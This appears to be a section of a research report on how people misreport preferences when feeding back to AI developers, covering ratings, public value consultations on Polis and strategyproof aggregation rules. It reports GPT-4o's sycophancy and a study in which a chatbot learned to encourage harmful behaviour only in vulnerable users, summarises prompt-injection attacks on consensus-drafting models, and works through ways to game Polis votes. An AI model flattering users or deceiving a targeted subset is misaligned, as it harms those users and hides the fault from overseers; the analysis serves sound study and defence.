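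Other research on hostile labels is also mixed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which treats hostile changes separately from random noise, cites many experiments in which false preferences corrupted a model, but also a proof that an attacker who adds false examples to an existing dataset may need many of them.

### Sincere ratings that made ChatGPT flattering

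The clearest case of user ratings damaging a deployed model does not appear to involve false ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal from thumbs ratings, had together caused the problem by weakening the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI observed that users sometimes favour more agreeable replies, and did not mention manipulation in its account. Users who click thumbs-up because they enjoy a compliment are reporting their own judgement.

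An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply wins when

$$0.5\,w > 0.2\,(1-w)$$

or when $w$ exceeds about 29%. At 25% the model learns to be candid, and at 35% it learns to flatter, although no user has rated anything differently.

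The usual checks did not stop the release. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company went with the users' verdict and later called this the wrong decision. More users would probably have given the same verdict, because a thumbs-up records how somebody feels about one reply rather than whether they will be glad of the advice a month later.

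Neither blocking fake accounts nor using a voting rule that rewards honesty would have helped here. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, test specifically for flattery, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay its release. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that thumbs-up data was safe to use at all. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he wrote, "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

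The harm from training on user feedback can fall on a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) simulated users who talked to a chatbot as they might to a therapist. Some of them rewarded it for endorsing harmful behaviour. Even when these users were a small minority, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage them, while it behaved properly with everyone else. Average ratings would still look good, so a company would have to examine vulnerable users' conversations separately to find the problem.

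### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, most users lost access to the older model. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the campaign's first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it in practical ways, such as having a business built around it.

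The protesters clearly cared what OpenAI did, and the reversal showed that they could affect it. But they pressed OpenAI by openly saying what they wanted, which is the opposite of misreporting. Marking down GPT-5 replies they thought were good in order to get GPT-4o back would have been strategic misreporting. Neither Lai's study nor Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes anybody organising such ratings.

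Their silence is weak evidence, because a hashtag study would miss plans made in private groups, and only OpenAI can see the ratings. Still, complaining publicly was a more promising tactic for the campaign than giving a false thumbs-down, which would have been lost among the ratings of hundreds of millions of other users. A public complaint reached OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who replied on Reddit.

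Altman's response also gave GPT-4o's supporters an incentive to use the model more than they otherwise would, because he said that OpenAI would look at how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it. If any did, the extra use did not prevent the model's retirement. In January 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% was roughly 100,000 people.

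The number of protest posts was a poor measure of how many people supported the protest. The 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. A company that counts posts or ratings without regard to who sent them will give more influence to the people who send the most.

If OpenAI had suspected a rating campaign, it could have tested for one by hiding the model's name from a random half of the people who used to choose GPT-4o. Higher ratings for GPT-5 from that half would have shown that the name affected people's answers, through either tactics or resentment. To separate the two, OpenAI could then have truthfully told a random half of those who still saw the name that their ratings would not influence which models it kept.

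### Topics that few people rate

A service may collect many ratings overall and still have very few on a particular subject. Suppose that 20 accounts compare two answers to a question about the mayor of a small town. Honest ratings would favour A, the accurate answer, by 11 to 9. Two of the 11 accounts that would favour A belong to a political rival of the mayor, who knows that A is better but wants the chatbot to repeat the rumour in B. If the rival rates B higher from both accounts, B wins by 11 to 9.

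The rival's two accounts supply 10% of the ratings, slightly more than the 9.1% a group of contractors would need to overturn the same 55% majority. On a question with 2,000 ratings, the two accounts would supply 0.1%.

With only 20 ratings, chance can also reverse the result. If 55% of all users prefer A, there is about a 25% chance that a majority of 20 honest ratings will go to B. If two of the 20 ratings always go to B, that chance rises to 42%. The company therefore can't infer from a win for B that somebody cheated, and it shouldn't have much confidence in a win for A either.

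A reward model applies what it learns from one question to others, which offers some protection. Ratings of answers about thousands of other politicians may teach it to prefer sourced claims to rumours. But it can't learn from them whether this mayor took a bribe. In the experiments by Hilel and colleagues, ordinary feedback on other subjects did little to correct false facts.

The people with the strongest motive to misreport are often those with an interest in a narrow subject, such as the owner of a small firm who wants favorable answers about the firm and unfavorable ones about a competitor. They may also be among the few who rate answers on that subject, so the company should count the people who rate each topic, as it should with contractors.

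Discarding ratings on topics with few raters would also discard those from honest experts, such as patients with a rare disease who supply most of the ratings on it. If the question is factual, the company can have an expert check the winning answer before training on it. Matters of taste can't be checked this way, so it may be better to ask for ratings from more people who had not volunteered them.

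## Misreporting in public consultations on AI values

Developers can ask a chosen group of people how a model should behave, rather than waiting for users to click. The answers may become written rules that apply to many topics, so one participant among a thousand can have much more influence than one user among hundreds of millions. Organisers usually tell participants that their answers count.

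### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The result was a constitution, a list of principles that a model learns to follow when it chooses between responses.

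For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and location. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries.

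The voting took place on Polis, open-source consultation software best known for its use in Taiwan. Polis builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, and then divides them into groups. A statement's "group-aware consensus" is the product of the estimated rates at which each group agrees with it:

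$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree, the score is 0.72. If everyone in the first group agrees and nobody in the second does, the score is zero, so a large group cannot give a statement a high score on its own.

Participants in the 2023 vote fell into two groups. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions.

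To measure the effect, researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

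The consultation therefore changed the model's behaviour, but modestly. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had no direct test of whether a model follows each of its principles, so we can't tell how much difference one manipulated principle would have made.

### OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the company's public rules for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four responses to each and explained their choices.

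OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an AI model separately proposed changes to reduce these disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

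The reviewers did not adopt everything the participants wanted. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models could write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow more tailored political content, although many participants wanted it, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a decision on erotica for adults. The update changed the text of the rules, and OpenAI did not report how much this changed a model's behaviour.

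The same participants had also rated criteria for a good response, from −10 to 10, and could write and rate their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these criteria and ratings into a public dataset. One version weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that a participant wrote has only one rating, so its author alone can give it the same weight as those 16 people by rating it 10.

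Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unclear, contradictory and irrelevant criteria, but this would miss a clear criterion with an exaggerated rating. There is no sign that anyone exploited the rule. When people ranked new responses, they preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, so the ratings evidently contained information about preferences.

### Motives for a false vote

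Consultations on AI values can meet all three conditions for strategic misreporting. They ask about disputed values that many people care about, the organisers stress that the answers will be used, and anyone can look up the Polis formula and work out which false answer would help them.

Participants in 2023 also had a reason to vote against statements they found acceptable. The constitution could include only 95 ideas, so rejecting one made room for another. But the cut-off depended on everyone's votes, and nobody could know in advance which statements would be close to it.

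There was also little conflict for a tactical voter to exploit. The median statement scored 0.25 on an index where 0 means that everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split. If nobody passes, that score corresponds to a split of 87.5 to 12.5 percent.

Participants in OpenAI's consultation would have found it harder to work out how to misreport to their advantage. They ranked responses without seeing the proposed rules, so they would have had to guess which rankings would lead a researcher to propose the change they wanted. They could still easily have ranked every response from one political side last.

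### Blocking a statement on Polis

The Polis formula makes it much easier to block a statement than to promote one. In 2023 the average statement received about 139 votes, so suppose two groups of 70 people vote on a statement. If 63 people in the first group and 60 in the second agree, the statement scores 0.77. If five extra accounts then join the second group and disagree, that group's agreement falls to 80% and the score falls to 0.72, just below the cut-off. The statement fails even though 85% of the accounts agree with it.

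If 63 people in the first group but only 28 in the second support a statement, promoting it would take 144 extra accounts in the second group. Those accounts would also have to vote like the second group on other statements, or Polis might place them elsewhere on the map.

A bloc of voters could do more damage if Polis treated it as a separate third group. If only 10% of that group agreed with the popular statement, the statement's score would fall from 0.77 to 0.08. But the bloc could not rely on being treated this way, because small changes in the calculation can change the number of groups. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) found that Polis had usually reported two groups across 119 consultations. When he recalculated the groups from the final votes, the number changed in 42 of the 112 consultations he could test.

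False votes can also affect which statements other people see. Polis chooses the next statement for each participant at random, with weights. From the software's code, Gelauff worked out that the weight is

$$\left[(1-p)\,a\,(E+1)\left(1 + 8 \cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

Here $S$ is the number of votes so far, and $E$ measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The smoothed rates of passing and agreeing are $p = (\text{passes}+1)/(S+2)$ and $a = (\text{agreements}+1)/(S+2)$. The last bracket favours new statements.

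Suppose a new statement's first five votes are three agreements and two disagreements. If five accounts had instead passed to hide it, with $E$ unchanged, its weight would be 576 times lower and few people would see it. Five honest people who passed because they found the statement confusing would have the same effect. The tactic would not have worked between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug gave every statement an equal chance of being shown.

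Polis also records an automatic "agree" vote for anyone who submits a statement, because it assumes that people agree with what they submit. Gelauff predicted people's views on their own statements from their other votes, and for 18.5% of the statements he could score, the prediction was disagreement. Some of these predictions must be wrong, but people may also submit a view they oppose to see how others respond. An auditor who took the automatic "agree" at face value could mistake them for liars.

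### Duplicate accounts

In its basic form, Polis identifies people by a cookie in their browser, so someone who clears their cookies can count as several people. An account must generally cast seven votes before Polis includes it in its groups. The median participant cast 28 votes in about four minutes, and at that pace one person could qualify 50 accounts in under an hour. They would probably need longer to affect a particular statement, because Polis selects which statement each account sees next. Organisers can require people to log in.

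The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says in *Gaming Polis* that people could game the system in several ways, but that many of these would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data". It gives few details, to avoid helping attackers, and offers large organisations help with authorising participants and analysing votes.

Outsiders could plausibly detect crude attacks in the published data, such as dozens of accounts that vote identically within a few minutes. Gelauff excluded two of 271 consultations because of concerns about the integrity of the votes, so outsiders can find some problems. But that figure doesn't show how common gaming is, because careful attackers would vary their votes. Outsiders also can't reproduce the groups that Polis reported, because each calculation starts from the previous one and Polis publishes only the last. To see whether suspicious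 accounts changed the result, an auditor would have to calculate new groups with and without them.

People have used false identities in other consultations. One scheme sent millions of fake comments and emails in the names of real citizens, according to a report by New York's attorney general discussed in Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments*. Investigators caught it because it was fairly crude. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that one operator can now run thousands of AI personas with different writing styles and schedules, which would evade detectors that look for copied text. Their paper is a forecast about online debate and does not test such a swarm on Polis.

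### Organised turnout

The clearest documented campaign in a Polis consultation took place when Taiwan was considering how to regulate Airbnb. Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, recalled that the company emailed all its members in Taiwan asking them to show their support on Polis. The members still split into three groups. One wanted Airbnb to meet certain legal requirements, another wanted landlords to have duties, and the third wanted guarantees of quality.

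Airbnb's email increased turnout among likely sympathisers, but it evidently could not control how they voted. The Computational Democracy Project argues that heavy turnout from one camp is valuable and does not count as gaming, partly because organisers may know less about that camp's views than they think.

The formula partly supports this argument. Suppose two groups of 70 people vote on a statement, and 90% of the first group and 40% of the second support it. Overall support is 65% and the consensus score is 0.36. If a campaign brings in another 140 people who vote like the first group, overall support rises to 77.5%, but the score stays at 0.36 because agreement within each group is unchanged. The campaign could still affect the score by changing how Polis draws the groups, and anyone who reported the overall percentage would be badly misled about public opinion.

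Small consultations are especially easy to swing this way. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted on Polis and 44 people who had invited themselves attended a workshop. An organisation that brought 30 members to the online vote would have accounted for more than a fifth of the voters.

### Lying, mobilising and persuading

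Suppose a consultation asks whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on political questions, and receives 120 votes in favour and 80 against. At least four kinds of campaign could have produced those totals.

| Campaign | Who voted | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 200 people, of whom 90 agree and another 30 pretend to | The 30 change their answers when these no longer affect the decision |
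| Mobilising | 125 people, of whom 45 agree, plus 75 supporters whom a campaign recruited | A random sample of the public gives a different result |
| Persuading | 200 people, of whom 90 agreed at first and 30 changed their minds | Surveys of the same people before and after the campaign |
| Duplicate accounts | 125 people, of whom 45 agree, one of them with 75 extra accounts | Identity checks find 125 people behind the 200 accounts |

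Only the first campaign requires anyone to misreport an opinion. The consultation's organiser could discourage this by changing what people can gain from a false vote, but that wouldn't affect the recruited supporters, who are telling the truth. Their votes show only what supporters think, so the organiser needs a random sample, or weights based on one, to estimate public opinion.

Persuasion is the hardest to judge, because changing people's minds is a normal part of politics. Much depends on whether the campaign told the truth. Before the Airbnb consultation, according to Tang, the company or its sympathisers edited Wikipedia pages that the organisers planned to use for a timeline, though Tang had no proof that an employee was responsible. If the edits were false, participants could have been misled and still voted honestly, so no test of their sincerity would have detected the problem.

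Honest votes can also suggest more agreement than the voters would recognise. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial. The software had found a consensus among statements that seemed to the association to have no real connection. Connor calls such results "illusions of consensus". People may sincerely agree that an AI should be fair and helpful, yet disagree about what it should do when the two conflict. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

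### Consensus statements written by language models

Some consultations ask people to write their opinions and then use a language model to draft a statement for the whole group. A participant can try to control the draft by writing text that the model will treat as an instruction. If this works, it gives them extra influence even if the opinion they promote is sincere.

Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, using opinions written by groups of about five people in a British experiment. For 62 policy questions, they replaced one person's opinion with manipulative text and had three small models (LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B) draft new statements. They measured how often the new statement kept the original statement's position (for, against or ambiguous).

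Without an attack, the rate was 100% by design, because they used only cases in which the original statement matched the group's balance of opinion. They report the effect of the attacks separately for each balance of opinion and give no overall average. Attacks lowered the rate sharply when the group was evenly divided, and all three models were vulnerable. Attacks had less effect when the group leaned clearly one way, and the most effective ones in those cases argued against the majority.

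An honest opinion stated just as forcefully might produce part of this effect. In a group of five, one forceful opinion can reasonably change a summary when the others are evenly split. The study compared the attacks with the original opinions, not with equally forceful honest ones, so it couldn't separate the effect of misreporting from that of forcefulness. It also used much smaller models than the best now available.

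Gudiño and colleagues then built a defence. A detector flagged 99.31% of the manipulative texts and none of the genuine opinions. A program reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, and the researchers trained the drafting model further to follow the balance of positions. The full system stopped every attack that pushed against a clear majority, but it still often turned an even split into a verdict for one side. Mistakes were usually rare when there was no attack, but in groups that leaned moderately against a proposal, the model changed its verdict in more than half of cases.

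OpenAI's consultation was open to similar manipulation, because an AI model read participants' explanations and proposed changes to the Model Spec. Manipulative text would still have had to get past the company's reviewers. In Anthropic's consultation, people, rather than a model, merged and reworded the statements, which prevented this kind of manipulation but gave more influence to whoever did the rewording.

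### Manipulating values before anyone collects them

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* summarises a paper by the institute's director, Seth Baum. Baum argues that any attempt to base an AI system on society's values depends on three choices that somebody can manipulate: who counts as a member of society, how to measure each person's values, and how to combine them. A designer could leave out people with opposing views, ask loaded questions or give some answers more weight, and still appear to defer to the public.

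Outsiders can manipulate the process too, for example by putting pressure on the designers. In the most extreme cases, they could change who makes up the society, through policies on who has children or even genocide. An AI system would then perpetuate the effects of the genocide even if it measured the survivors' values accurately.

Both companies had to make Baum's three choices. Anthropic's consultation left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's left out people who couldn't read English. OpenAI chose the prompts, while Anthropic's team wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by the company's constitution. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues think these 21 probably made little difference, since participants voted on 275 statements. Anthropic's team also had to decide how many ideas to keep, and a higher or lower cut-off would have produced a different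 constitution from the same votes.

It would be unfair to call all of this manipulation in the ordinary sense, because somebody has to make these choices, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues explained theirs and published the data so that others could try alternatives. Baum uses the word broadly enough to include the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed who counted and which he considers a good manipulation. In his view, after showing that a choice affected the result, people still need ethical reasons to decide whether the choice was good.

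### Selection, identity checks, deliberation and advisory results

Random selection is the best protection against organised turnout, because campaigners cannot choose to take part. If 1% of adults belong to an organised group, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them and almost never more than 20. In the 2023 consultation, the average statement received votes from about one participant in seven. At that rate, only one or two of the ten would vote on a typical statement, fewer than the five accounts needed to block the popular statement in the earlier example.

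A survey company recruited Anthropic's participants to match the population on a few characteristics, so the sample was not strictly random. Recruiting this way still makes it hard for a campaign to get its members into the sample. But people who didn't volunteer for the topic may care less about it and answer carelessly. Participants had to vote 30 times before adding a statement, which helped reduce nonsense and repetition.

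Identity checks prevent duplicate accounts but do not stop real people from coordinating. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) simulated an online deliberation in which nobody could vote twice but some participants worked together. In the obvious attack, they wrote ordinary arguments and linked them to their side's leading argument to borrow its support. This had no detectable effect on how completely the selected arguments covered the debate, however many people took part. An organiser who tested only this attack would have concluded that the system was safe, but a less obvious strategy did severe damage, and the remedy was to change a single rule.

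Deliberation makes lying more awkward, because other participants can ask for reasons and point out contradictions. But it also shows people what others want, which a tactical voter needs to know. Polis lets participants see one another's statements but not reply to them, so it gives tactical voters some of this information without exposing them to questions.

Participants gain less from a false answer when the result of a consultation is only advisory. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but the company's reviewers can reject what the public asks for, as they did with tailored political content. Participants who expect this have less reason to lie, but also less reason to answer carefully. Someone who badly wants to change the rules may then gain more by lobbying the reviewers than by falsifying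 a ranking.

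## Rules and payments that discourage misreporting, and their costs

A developer can also try to make lying pointless. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, the honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. The first person can lower the average by reporting 0, but doing so doesn't change the median.

Suppose the other two had given 4 and 8. If the third person honestly reports 3, the median is 4. Falsely reporting 0 leaves it at 4, and falsely reporting 5 raises it to 5, further from the 3 they wanted. Anyone whose honest rating is above or below the median can move it only away from that rating, and anyone whose honest rating is the median already has the result they want.

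Economists call a rule like this strategyproof. Let $t_i$ be person $i$'s true answer, $r_i$ any other answer they could give, $r_{-i}$ everybody else's answers, $f$ the rule, and $u_i$ the value of the result to person $i$. The rule is strategyproof if

$$u_i\big(f(t_i, r_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big)$$

for every person, every true and false answer, and every set of answers from the others. Honesty has to be the best choice even when other people lie, so nobody gains by guessing what the others will do.

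The median meets this standard only if annotators want the result to be as close as possible to their own rating. An annotator who thinks a response deserves a 3, but wants a rival response to win, would like the first response's rating to be as low as possible. If the other two annotators give it 1 and 6, an honest 3 makes the median 3, while a false 0 lowers it to 1.

### When responses differ in several respects

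Taking a separate median for each quality of a response does not solve the problem. Suppose that a chatbot can give a warm reply or a detailed one, but not both, and three annotators value them as follows:

| Annotator | Warm reply | Detailed reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

The detailed reply has the higher median, so it wins. Annotator 1 prefers the warm reply and claims to value it at 10. This raises the warm reply's median to 5, so it wins instead, although the total value to the three annotators falls from 10 to 9.

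Annotator 1 benefits from exaggerating because the chatbot has to trade off warmth against detail. Both medians are positive, so if the chatbot could be warm and detailed at once, it would be, and annotator 1 would gain nothing by exaggerating.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem for responses with any number of qualities. In their model, each annotator has a weight for every quality and values a response at the weighted sum of its qualities. The developer wants the highest average value across annotators.

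Single labels are partly random in this model, so it makes sense to define a lie as a whole pattern of answers based on false weights. Someone who honestly scores A 0.41 above B will still choose B 40% of the time. A single vote for B is therefore no evidence of a lie, but choosing B 90% of the time would depart from that person's true weights.

### How one annotator can ruin the result

Some newer methods estimate each annotator's preferences separately, to treat minorities better than ordinary training does. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that these methods can also reward lying. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, picks the result that is best for whoever does worst under it, which gives people a reason to appear worse off than they are. Suppose reply A is worth 0.5 to each of two annotators, while reply B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. The method picks A, because the worse-off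 person gets 0.5 instead of 0.375. If the first annotator pretends to dislike one of A's qualities so much that A seems worth 0 to them, the method picks B, which the first annotator prefers.

Methods that maximise the average can fail more severely. Suppose reply A is worth 1 to each of ten annotators and 0 to an eleventh, while reply B is worth 0.01 to the eleventh and 0 to everyone else. The eleventh annotator claims to love a quality that only B has and reports that B is worth 10.1. B's reported total then exceeds A's total of 10, so B wins, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01.

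Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, an annotator conveys a strong preference by choosing consistently. The ten honest people pick A about 73% of the time, while the liar picks B more than 99.99% of the time. The liar would therefore score highest in the group on a quality check based on repeat consistency.

The example also depends on how strong a preference the method accepts. If the method capped every annotator's claim at 2, the liar would lose 10 to 2. Ordinary training on pooled labels has a similar cap built in, because a person who supplies an eleventh of the labels can change only those.

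### Why honesty can cost almost everything

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can do $k$ times worse than the best possible result, where $k$ is the number of annotators. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite style of reply, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten value a neutral style at 0.99, so it is worth 9.9 in total, while each favourite is worth about 1.

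The developer would like to choose the neutral style. But by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule that can pick any of three or more replies must always follow the same person. That person gets a favourite worth 1, and the group loses about nine-tenths of the possible value. Adding chance to the rule does not solve this, because a strategyproof lottery can only decide whose favourite wins or choose between two fixed options. If there are many possible compromises, it will seldom pick the one that everybody likes.

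This is a worst case. If all ten annotators had the same favourite, following any one of them would cost nothing.

### The median-based algorithm

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and then use medians. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows ("MLE" stands for maximum likelihood estimate):

1. Keep each annotator's labels separate and find the weights that make those labels most probable.
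2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the annotator reported. The region shrinks as the annotator supplies more labels.
3. Take one possible set of weights from every annotator's region and find the median weight for each quality. Repeat this for all combinations, which gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score each possible version of the AI system by the lowest value it gets anywhere in that range, and choose the version with the highest such score.

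The last step, the "pessimistic" part, stops the developer from choosing a system that looks good only because of an error in the estimates.

The algorithm's guarantee requires that the system can vary every quality independently, as when the chatbot can be warm and detailed at once. The outcome for each quality then depends only on whether its median weight is positive or negative. An annotator who wants more warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, because if the median is positive they get more warmth by answering honestly, and if it is negative despite their honest answer, a larger positive number will not change it. The independence assumption fails in the example with ten favourite styles, because choosing one style excludes the others.

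Even under this assumption the rule is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ can gain at most

$$\text{constant} \times \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of qualities, $n$ is the number of labels from each annotator, and $\kappa_i$ is larger if the comparisons that annotator judged reveal little about some of the systems the developer might choose. Four times as many labels from each person halves the limit.

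If everyone is honest, the upper bound on the gap between the result and the best average has two parts. The first is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of annotators. The second comes from errors in the estimated weights and is proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels from each annotator. A developer who doubles the number of annotators therefore needs about four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part from growing. Few projects could afford that for long, though the actual loss may be much smaller than the upper bound.

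The first part shrinks only if the median of people's weights approaches their average as the group grows, which it does if opinions are spread evenly on both sides of the average. In the college example, the average value of the grant information is 1.2 but the median is −1, and recruiting more students would not close that gap.

These results are proofs about idealised annotators, not trials with human ones. A developer could test its own rule by simulating annotators and searching for the lie that benefits each one most. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the same test for auctions designed by neural networks. They warn that a weak search can miss the most beneficial lie and make a rule look safer than it is.

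Other researchers accept that some misreporting will benefit those who do it, and try to limit the gain. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method under which each group does best by reporting its favourite response truthfully and can gain only a limited amount by misreporting its other preferences. The proof assumes that a group cares only about how often the system gives its favourite response.

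### Strategyproof rules on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse rules that settle each question separately. The developer could take a majority vote between two responses, or use random dictatorship, which means picking an annotator at random and choosing the response that person prefers. An annotator who is picked gets what they want by answering honestly, and the answers of those who aren't picked make no difference. The developer doesn't have to draw an annotator for every reply, because in the researchers' model a single AI system can usually reproduce the average effect of the random draws.

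They also prove that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof. The training questions must resemble those the system will get in use, annotators must answer without error, and the system must choose between responses at random, at rates that match the pooled labels on average. This is consistent with the finding that Borda count rewards tactical voting. In the earlier example, the 20 tactical voters' lie moved ten percentage points of wins from A to B and left C, their favourite, at 65%. If the system chooses at random in this way, those voters get more of B, the response they like least, and no more of C. The lie helps them only if the developer optimises so hard that the system always gives the top-ranked response.

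Random dictatorship can be very wasteful. In the college example it would do worse than a coin toss, showing the grant information 20% of the time for an average value of 0.24 per student instead of 1.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people care intensely and the majority slightly prefers the opposite.

They also measured the loss on existing data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, the last from 2,387 annotators. The strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the best possible value in all four, because none had an intense minority facing a nearly indifferent majority. That is encouraging for developers with similar questions. But they assumed that people's recorded choices were honest, and in the chatbot data both this rule and ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than a coin toss would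 have.

A developer could instead guarantee everyone a minimum, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this while lowering the average as little as possible. Anyone who would fall below the minimum gets extra weight, so people again have an incentive, as in MaxMin-RLHF, to exaggerate how badly off they are.

### Charging people for influence

Payments can remove the incentive to lie while preserving the best compromise. The standard method, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their answer causes everyone else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that researchers have adapted it to combine several reward models.

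In the example with warm and detailed replies, annotator 1 can still make the warm reply win by claiming to value it at 10. But annotators 2 and 3 together would have got 8 from the detailed reply and now get 6, so annotator 1 has to pay 2. That is more than the 1 annotator 1 gains from the lie, so lying is no longer worthwhile.

The method assumes that people can put a price on the model's behaviour and will pay it. The method may suit companies bidding to influence a shared system. It would be hard to explain to a contractor on an hourly wage, and in a public consultation it would give richer people more influence.

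### Paying for honest comparisons

Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers, so the developer doesn't need to know the truth. A simple bonus for agreement works badly because it rewards people for guessing the majority answer. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment for pairwise comparisons that avoids this problem in some settings.

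It works with three responses and three people. Dana compares A with B, Eli compares C with B, and Fay compares C with A. Each reports +1 if the first response in their pair is better and −1 if the second is. Dana's payment is

$$s_{\text{Dana}} \times s_{\text{Eli}} - s_{\text{Dana}} \times s_{\text{Fay}}$$

If Dana prefers A to B, that suggests A is good or B is poor, so C should be more likely to beat B than to beat A. Suppose Dana puts these chances at 60% and 40%. An honest report of +1 then earns 0.4 on average, while a false −1 loses 0.4. If all three annotators always report +1 without reading anything, they earn nothing, whereas a simple agreement bonus would have paid them in full. The company can add a constant to every payment so that nobody ends up owing money.

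Answering honestly is the best strategy here only if the others are honest, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. If all the annotators reversed their answers, they would earn just as much, though they would have to coordinate to do this.

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. A person who switched to random answers while the others stayed honest would also have earned less. But nobody in the data had ranked the sushi for this payment, and the test compared honesty with random answers, not with deliberate attempts to promote one kind of sushi. The people were also unusually alike, as all were women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings, and most had grown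 up in the same part of Japan.

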